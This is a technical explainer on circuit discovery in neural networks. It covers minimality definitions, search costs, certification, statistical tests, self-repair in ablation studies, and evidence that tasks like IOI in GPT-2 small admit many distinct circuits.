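|---|---|---|
| +2, +3, −3 | 2 | Yes |
| +3, −3 | 0 | No |
| +2, −3 | −1 | No |
| +2, +3 | 5 | No |
| +2 | 2 | Yes |

Suppose a circuit has three components, two of which contribute +3 and −3. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so all three appear essential. But the +3 and −3 cancel out, so removing both of those components leaves a sufficient circuit with only one component.

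Three more components, contributing +1, −1 and 0, are enough to illustrate all four definitions. The full model's output is still 2.

| Definition | What a sufficient circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | +2, +3, −3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | +3, −1 |
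| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer components | +2 |

The definitions become stricter down the table, and each example fails the requirement in the next row. The six-component circuit is only quasi-minimal, because removing +2 breaks it but removing 0 changes nothing. The pair +3 and −1 is subset-minimal because neither component is sufficient alone, but +2 is sufficient by itself. Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement, since a circuit with one essential component and a thousand useless ones would meet it.

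*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* uses a similar example to criticise Wang and colleagues' minimality score, which checks whether removing a head changes performance after some set of other heads has already been removed. The circuit with +2, +3 and −3 passes this check. The pair +2 and −3 also passes, because the score counts improvements as well as losses, even though removing −3 would make the pair sufficient. Minimality also depends on the choice of units. If a researcher treats +3 and −3 as a single component, that component contributes 0, and the circuit is no longer locally minimal.

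### When removing parts one at a time is enough

A greedy search, much like ACDC, tests each component of the full model in turn and removes it if the circuit still passes without it. One pass may not even produce a locally minimal circuit. Suppose the contributions are +0.6, −0.3 and +1.7, and the search tests them in that order. Removing +0.6 leaves 1.4, which fails, so +0.6 stays. Removing −0.3 leaves 2.3, which passes. Removing +0.6 would now leave 1.7, which also passes, but the search has already tested that component. Repeating the search until a full pass removes nothing guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

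Even repeated passes can't simplify the circuit with +2, +3 and −3, because the search tests removing only one component at a time. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy removal does find a subset-minimal circuit if the sufficiency test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit always leaves it sufficient.

If sufficiency is monotonic, one pass of the search is enough to find a minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the search returns a circuit C that contains a smaller sufficient circuit C′. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′. The search kept c, so removing it must have made the circuit at that stage insufficient. But that circuit contained all of C, so even without c it contained all of C′. By monotonicity, it would have been sufficient without c, which is a contradiction.

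Contributions that cancel violate monotonicity. In the example, +2 is sufficient, but adding +3 raises the output to 5, so the circuit is no longer sufficient. Real language models contain similar opposing contributions, such as those of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A circuit that excludes these heads and matches the model may stop matching it when a researcher adds one of them.

Van Breda and Acar avoid removing components one at a time for most of their search because they think the order of removal can lead to larger or incorrect circuits. Their evolutionary algorithm changes many components at once and penalises both circuit size and lost performance. They then try removing each remaining component individually, which rarely makes the circuit smaller. This is encouraging, but the check can establish only local minimality.

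### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Stronger guarantees usually require more sufficiency tests. The table gives the number needed for a graph with n edges and for GPT-2 small.

| Procedure | Guarantee | Tests | GPT-2 small (32,491 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Subset-minimal, if the test is monotone | n | 32,491 |
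| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 528 million |
| Testing every circuit | Cardinally minimal | 2ⁿ | A number with 9,781 digits |

The binary search puts the edges in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the circuit still passes, the search removes half of the remaining edges. If it fails, the search restores half of those it removed. The full model passes and the empty circuit fails, so at some point in the order, removing one more edge must break the circuit. The search narrows the range until it finds such a point, but it may leave thousands of unnecessary edges later in the order.

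In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied whether an algorithm could quickly find the smallest circuit in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network than a transformer. Deciding whether any circuit of a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed circuit is easy to check but no known algorithm can find one quickly in every case. If the circuit has to work on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe this class is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit involves ruling out a failure on every possible input. Many versions of the problem remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

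These results concern the worst case, and the problems may be easier on trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues also note that quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find, and that researchers can translate some of the hard problems into logical formulas for SAT solvers, programs that often handle large formulas well even though they can be slow in the worst case. But a search that finishes quickly on GPT-2 small has not necessarily found the smallest circuit.

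### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

A sufficiency test normally covers a finite set of inputs, so a circuit could fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it passed. Hadad and colleagues rule this out within a chosen range. They join the full model and the circuit into one network that feeds the same input to both. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks that

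|f(z) − f_C(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the range.

Here f is the model's logit for the right answer, f_C is the circuit's, and δ is the tolerance. The range might include every image that differs from a given image by at most ε at each pixel.

All their experiments used small vision models, whose components were neurons or image filters. They ran the same greedy search twice, once testing each candidate circuit on a few images and once certifying it over the whole range.

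| Task | Components in model | Circuit size, ordinary test | Circuits that held over the range | Circuit size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The certified circuits held over the range by construction and were only slightly larger. The ordinary test used three images per circuit, so testing on more might have narrowed the gap. Certification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

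The verifier can also test a circuit against a range of replacement values. The complement receives the activations that the full model produces on a second image, and the circuit has to pass for every choice of that image within the range. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this stricter test only 33% to 63% of the time.

Certifying both ranges together can make the test monotone if the range of replacement images includes the range of inputs. The circuit must then pass for every permitted combination of values in its complement. Adding a component to the circuit fixes that component at its true value, which was already permitted, so the larger circuit passes too. In the example, suppose the three contributions can vary independently over the ranges 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and −3 to 0. The +2 component is no longer sufficient alone, because the total could be anywhere from −1 to 5.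 The circuit now needs all three components, so it is subset-minimal. This guarantee assumes that components can take any combination of their individual values, which is false for two components that always cancel because they respond to the same input.

With a monotone test, it is sometimes possible to prove that a circuit is the smallest that passes. Hadad and colleagues list groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the full model. Every sufficient circuit must include at least one component from each group, which sets a minimum size. Some of the greedy circuits for handwritten digits had this size, so no smaller circuit could pass.

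The method can't yet handle a model like GPT-2 small. Verifiers work on some networks of around a million parameters, but transformers are still difficult to verify.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that does work on GPT-2 small. It covers changes to the set of prompts used in the search. They repeatedly delete each prompt with probability p, run an existing search method on the remaining prompts, and count how often it selects each edge. An edge enters the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs. With high statistical confidence, this decision would stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

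r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, these circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. Many of the edges that EAP-IG selected therefore depended on the particular prompts. However, the guarantee covers only whether the procedure would choose the same edges again, so a redundant edge that the search selects every time would remain in the circuit.

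### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six existing circuits for sufficiency, necessity and minimality. The null hypothesis, or default assumption, in each test is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit fails if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption, and otherwise passes.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if rejected |
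|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | The circuit and the model perform differently |
| Independence | The complement's scores are statistically unrelated to the model's | The complement still has information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has more effect than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | The edge is unnecessary |

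The minimality test needs some irrelevant edges for comparison. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, which they assume contributes nothing to the task, then remove one of the edges the path added and record the change in the score. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. Because they test every edge in the circuit, they divide the significance threshold by the number of edges to reduce the risk of a false rejection.

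Two of the circuits came from models compiled from known programs, and four came from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Edges | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| List reversal (compiled) | 11 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 6 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | 24 | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |
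| Greater-than | 235 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | 963 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits performed exactly as well as their models and had no unnecessary edges. None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the other three outperformed their models on 3% to 10%. The Python documentation circuit passed the minimality test according to the main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half its edges were significant.

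Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test with too little data will rarely reject anything. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The minimality test also removes only one edge at a time, so passing it indicates local minimality at best, and the circuit with +2, +3 and −3 would probably pass.

Shi and colleagues found substantial failures of minimality. They could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of steadily declining, so the test is not monotone. They point to the negative name movers as one likely reason.

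### Random circuits as a baseline

A circuit can fail these strict tests and still be useful, so Shi and colleagues also compared each one with 100 random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen number of edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Python documentation circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30%.

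Many studies compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs that had the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This gives 95% confidence that a given circuit would outperform at least 97% of such subgraphs. But random subgraphs can be easy to beat. If one contains 1% of the edges, it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including a particular three-edge path. Random circuits built from complete paths are harder to beat. Neither comparison can show that a circuit is minimal, since the greater-than circuit outperformed much larger random circuits even though half its edges were unnecessary.

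Researchers still need to measure how random circuits score, because the score may not be zero. In *Query Circuits*, random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam questions, partly because the study's measure can't go below 0, so random errors push the average up. The complements of the discovered circuits scored about the same, which suggests that little of the relevant computation remained in them.

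A random baseline is also useful for testing necessity. Shi and colleagues compared removing each of the four circuits from trained models with removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing the real circuit did more damage in all four cases when the random edges came from outside the circuit, and in all but the Python documentation case when they came from the whole model. However, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from counterfactual prompts, though not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially with counterfactual replacement values.

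## Why do models often keep working after a pathway is removed?

Removing part of a model can do less damage than expected because later components change their output and offset some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes ablation results harder to interpret.

To measure it, we need to know how much damage to expect. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so part of its influence reaches the logits without passing through any later component. This part is its direct effect, which researchers calculate with the final normalisation held fixed. If nothing downstream reacted, ablating the component would lower the right answer's logit by exactly its direct effect. The difference is the self-repair:

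self-repair = direct effect removed − fall in the logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has offset 0.3, and this offset is the self-repair. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, the self-repair would be −0.2, which means that later components relied on the head and now work less well.

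The first known case was the IOI circuit, where backup heads take over when the three name movers are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the name movers using their own prompts, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

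### From whole layers to single neurons

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect on the output should have done by itself, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers.

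Two kinds of change partly compensated for the ablation. First, later attention layers contributed more to the answer. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Second, some later MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

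Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be a necessary cause of backup heads, because this Chinchilla model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair in several model families. Some of it came from the final normalisation step. If S and S′ are the normalisation divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component reacts, then

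change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation has offset 0.19 of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and 100% when they set it to zero. They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough indication. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

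Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in later MLP blocks. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The self-repair is 0.7x, even though no component has taken over the lost function. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

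Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism explains most of the recovery. They say the components that seem to repair the damage already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and usually counteract it. Ablation removes what they were counteracting. An ordinary ablation inserts only one value, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal is lost from one that responds in proportion to the signal. The researchers therefore varied the inserted value in steps.

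They had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and the contrast between them is Δ = a′ − a. Inserting any value v then corresponds to a dose

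λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which goes past a full swap. On the false statement, the dose is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the original signal.

Other ablations also give different doses on different prompts. The dose from mean ablation averages 0 over a balanced dataset, but it is large for any pair with a small contrast. If the overall mean is 2 and a pair's activations are 2.6 and 2.4, the dose on the first prompt is −5. The largest dose in the real data had a magnitude of 5.1. When a replacement comes from a random prompt of the same task, the dose is near 1 if that prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite answer.

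The researchers then measured how much each later unit contributed at every dose. They set the core to the dose, replaced the unit's activation with the one it would have on the partner prompt under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the preference for the right verdict fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution E was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is its response to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. For one Gemma neuron on false statements, the fitted line is −0.10 − 0.73λ. This neuron lowers the right verdict's advantage by 0.83 in the intact model and by only 0.10 at a dose of 0. At a dose of −1, it raises the advantage by 0.62. A standard ablation that happened to give a dose of 0 would therefore show 0.73 of apparent repair,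 entirely because the neuron lowers the advantage less.

Of the 81 units the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not apply to other components, because the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three original doses predicted the results even better. The evidence therefore supports a smooth response over a sudden switch, but it does not specifically support a straight line. The response levels off beyond a full swap.

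Units whose input weights aligned better with the core's output also responded more strongly, with larger slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). However, the alignment did not predict the sign of the slope, and it predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

### How well the dose account fits earlier results

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven acted as counterweights to the core. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89, while the next strongest slope was −0.13. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7, through which it receives much of the core's signal.

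The results for the backup name movers were less clear. Four of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified followed the line, but heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The other two are in the same layer as the core, so the core cannot influence them. The study also counts head 11.6 as a backup name mover, which Wang and colleagues did not. We would also expect a true backup to have a negative slope, since its contribution should rise as the name movers' signal weakens.

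A backup and an opponent differ in how much they contribute in the intact model, where the dose is 1. One Mistral neuron that Ahmad and colleagues class as a counterweight contributes 0.095 − 0.093λ at dose λ. That is almost nothing in the intact model (0.002), 0.095 at a dose of 0, and 0.188 at −1. An ordinary ablation study would call this neuron a dormant backup. In the dose account, the core's signal cancels support that the neuron receives from elsewhere. Both accounts describe the same behaviour, because a backup that stays inactive while the main component works must be receiving some signal that suppresses it. Rushing and Nanda had suggested something similar for IOI. The backup heads also move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The name movers may act first and remove the cue that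 the backup heads respond to.

The account fits the MLP blocks in Chinchilla and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found, which also worked against the answer and did so less after the ablation. It might also explain why self-repair is noisy, since the dose changes from prompt to prompt. On the IOI task, mean ablation gave head 9.6 a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. But Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier data, so applying their account to it remains a plausible guess. Their results also don't rule out normalisation as a cause. It explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units they checked, but they swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting them does.

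In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of repair contributes. They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that most increased the correct name's logit on IOI prompts, then split the resulting self-repair into three parts.

| Source | Repair (logits) |
|---|---|
| Known suppression heads lowering the right name less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLP blocks | 0.51 |
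| Final normalisation | About 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

The known suppression heads account for about a third of the repair. They could not have added much more by suppressing less, since they lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model. The opposing heads identified so far are therefore only part of the explanation, but the split does not refute the dose account, because the second row could include other counterweights as well as backups.

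The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing a direct effect of 0.5 logits from each. The 410-million-parameter model offset all of it and ended slightly above its original score, whereas the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. The smaller model had more suppression to release, 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. Size is probably not the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70%, although on a different task and after losing whole layers. Most circuit research uses small models, where self-repair may be more likely to hide a component's importance.

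### Two routes that each suffice

A model can also keep working after an ablation without any other component changing its output. This happens in an OR gate, where two routes run all the time and either is enough, but not in an AND gate, which needs both.

The result also depends on whether the experiment starts from a working model. Noising starts with the original prompt and replaces signals with counterfactual ones, while denoising starts with the counterfactual prompt and restores original signals.

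| Experiment | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: both routes on, cut one | Still works | Stops |
| Denoising: both routes off, restore one | Starts | Still off |

Noising finds both routes of an AND gate. Most search algorithms use only noising, so they tend to keep just one route of an OR gate, where denoising would find both. A gradient method such as EAP may miss both routes, since a small change to either one has no effect while the other is on.

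Chen and colleagues therefore run the search with both noising and denoising, keeping about the same number of edges each time. They label edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER, meaning their effects add up. To test these labels, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, although the way the researchers chose the OR edges partly guarantees this.

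OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. The combined search found circuits about as faithful as those found by noising alone with the same number of edges, and removing its circuits damaged the model more. The combined search does not separately identify more complex relationships, such as an XOR gate, which responds only when exactly one route is on. It can also mislabel ADDER edges as AND or OR if one of its component searches keeps many more edges than the other.

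Gong and colleagues take a different approach, which starts from a set S of components that the researcher already knows about. They measure how much ablating each other head u changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with S removed. The score is the growth in this effect:

score(u) = size of (z_S − z_S,u) − size of (z − z_u).

Here z is the vector of logits, and the subscripts list what the researcher has removed. The size is a squared length that takes the intact model's probabilities into account. An irrelevant head scores 0 because it has no effect in either condition, and so does a head that is equally important in both. A dormant backup scores highly because it has no effect at first and a large one later. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, whether researchers measure its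 activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone.

With the three name movers as S, the method ranked the eight known backup heads above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. The best score based only on the intact model reached 0.67, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers also tested 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage from removing them. These averaged only 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the selected heads at their ordinary outputs, performance fell sharply. Adding these heads to the circuit reduced its measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. But the method depends on the choice of S, and researchers who had missed the name movers would have no reason to look for their backups.

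### Removing the same edge from the circuit and the model

If a circuit leaves out backup routes, it should be more fragile than the model. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by removing the same edge from both. For each edge e in one of their circuits C, they calculated

KL(M‖M without e) and KL(M‖C without e),

where M is the full model. They did this for four tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits that kept between about 1% and 4% of the edges.

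Every edge that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects rose together almost linearly. But removing some edges had no effect in the model and a small effect in the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed backup components, or that the full model compensates for the removal in a way the circuit cannot. Another possible reason is that both measurements compare the output with that of the full model, and the circuit's output already differs slightly before any edge is removed, so its measurement does not start from zero. An edge can therefore look necessary in a circuit when the model can do without it, and the researchers recommend checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

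### What a null result can establish

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, the model can do the task without that component's usual signal, given the value inserted in its place and with the rest of the model running. The component may still have contributed to the output in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation. Further experiments can distinguish between the possible explanations for the unchanged output.

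| Why the output may not change | Experiment that would show it |
|---|---|
| A later component relaxes or takes over | Hold later components at their ordinary outputs and repeat the ablation |
| Normalisation amplifies the remaining signal | Freeze the divisor |
| A second route was already enough | Restore each route alone on the counterfactual prompt, or cut both |
| The inserted value still carries the signal | Try several values, including one from a prompt with the opposite answer |
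| The component has no influence on the task | All of these tests also find no effect |

Self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exactly how important each component is. Rushing and Nanda note that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs in it. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when the model repairs part of the damage. Errors are more likely with borderline components, or on narrow tasks such as IOI where the repair can be nearly complete.

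Ablating components in groups gives stronger evidence, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. If three heads could each perform the same function, ablating them one at a time or in pairs would still show no effect.

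## Does each task have a single circuit?

A task may have more than one circuit, although researchers often write about "the IOI circuit". The model may do the task with one computation that many circuits capture equally well, or different prompts may need different computations and therefore different circuits. These cases are easy to confuse because repeated searches return circuits with different edges in both.

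### Every circuit in a tiny network

GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits for anyone to count the faithful ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them, a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For every circuit, they measured the share of inputs on which its answer differed from the network's, and for many circuits that share was zero.

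Counting the subsets of connections makes this less surprising. If the network has one output neuron, it has 18 connections, which form 2¹⁸ (262,144) subsets. XOR has only four possible input combinations, so a circuit that outputs true or false can compute only 2⁴ (16) different functions. Many subsets must therefore compute the same function, although the count doesn't guarantee that many compute XOR.

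Méloux and colleagues also tried to interpret each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation specifies which activations of a neuron mean 0 and which mean 1. It is consistent if the gates always predict the values the network produces at the next step. The same circuit often had several consistent interpretations.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and their intermediate steps differ. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in more than one place.

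These results show that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique. We can't infer from them how much room for alternative explanations remains in a language model, which has many more edges but also has to handle many more inputs.

### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits. They ran DiscoGP, the search method that learns on-off masks, several times on GPT-2 small and added a penalty for sharing edges with the circuits from other runs. On the IOI task, they found two circuits that chose the right name on 100% of prompts but overlapped by only 4.1%. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other datasets, covering grammar and Python documentation, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5.1%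 to 11.0% and were at least 91% accurate.

The study's penalised IOI circuits had about 930 edges on average. At that size, an overlap of 4.1% means about 73 shared edges, whereas two random sets of edges would share about 27. The two circuits' components overlapped by 64.2%, but each circuit included around 70% of all components, so two random selections would have overlapped by about 54%. The circuits therefore differ mainly in which connections they use.

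Chen, Jin and colleagues then compared 20 penalised IOI circuits. Together these used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core. However, the circuits do seem to share a small one, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 shared edges also reached over 90% accuracy when everything else was set to zero.

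Other search methods also gave varying results. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. EAP selected different edges when they changed the names in the prompts, which should make no difference to the task.

Some of this freedom comes from a loose objective, because more sets of edges can favour the right answer than can reproduce everything the model predicts. Edge Pruning's usual objective is to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and with it the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.34. When the researchers rewarded only the right answer, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064. On the Python documentation task, the same change reduced it from 0.344 to 0.109.

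### A counting argument for many circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. List the scores for all the prompts in a row of D numbers, and let B be the most that one edge can change any of them. A circuit with s edges then changes each score by an amount between −sB and sB. If we round these changes to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of possible results is at most

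K = (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ,

with 2sB/δ rounded up to a whole number. If there are more than K circuits with s edges, at least two must round to the same result. Their scores then differ by at most δ on every prompt, and if one circuit always favours its answer by more than 2δ, the other must give the same answers. A further count shows that when there are enough circuits, two of them will also have few edges in common.

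The argument is weaker for large datasets, because K multiplies with every added prompt. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁸³¹ possible circuits with 930 of its 32,491 edges. Even if δ is as large as B, this exceeds K only up to about 560 prompts with one score each. The count also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. Contributions also don't simply add up when a search cuts most of the network. The argument makes duplicate circuits plausible, but the experiments are better evidence.

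### A circuit of three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a chain of three edges:

input → MLP block 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output.

With all edges outside this circuit set to zero, the model predicted the right name on 86.7% of prompts. The circuit includes head 10.7, which is surprising because that head is a negative name mover, a type of head that lowers the logit of any name it attends to.

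The circuit probably works by counting names. It includes the head's value input but not its query or key input, which determine where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every position. In the usual example, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit more than Mary's, and the circuit would predict "Mary". If so, the circuit gives the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues described.

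Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model and left everything else running.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable, and the conference version's abstract repeats this. But the pattern is strange for a chain, where cutting any one link stops the signal and cutting a second should make little further difference. The results would make more sense for three parallel routes, any two of which were enough. One pair is particularly puzzling. Once head 10.7 can't write directly to the output, its value input can matter only through the few components after it, yet cutting that input as well reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. The table needs independent replication before it can support a conclusion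 about any of the edges.

Other experiments suggest that the three edges matter a lot. When the researchers removed them from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they kept the search from using these edges, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

The search could avoid all three edges only when the researchers ran it separately on the ABBA and BABA prompts. They take this as evidence that the core is not essential. But splitting the prompts also makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in an ABBA prompt and always the second in a BABA prompt. A circuit can therefore pick the right name by position alone. A better test would be to run a circuit found on one kind of prompt on the other kind.

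### Why the complement fails

When one of these IOI circuits was removed, the rest of the model averaged about 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. This is surprising because the rest of the model can include most of another circuit that can do the task alone. For example, if circuits A and B overlap by 4.1%, removing A leaves more than 90% of B's edges.

One possible reason is that the few edges A and B share are essential, so removing A also removes the edges B most depends on. The drop to 52.3% after removing only three edges supports this explanation.

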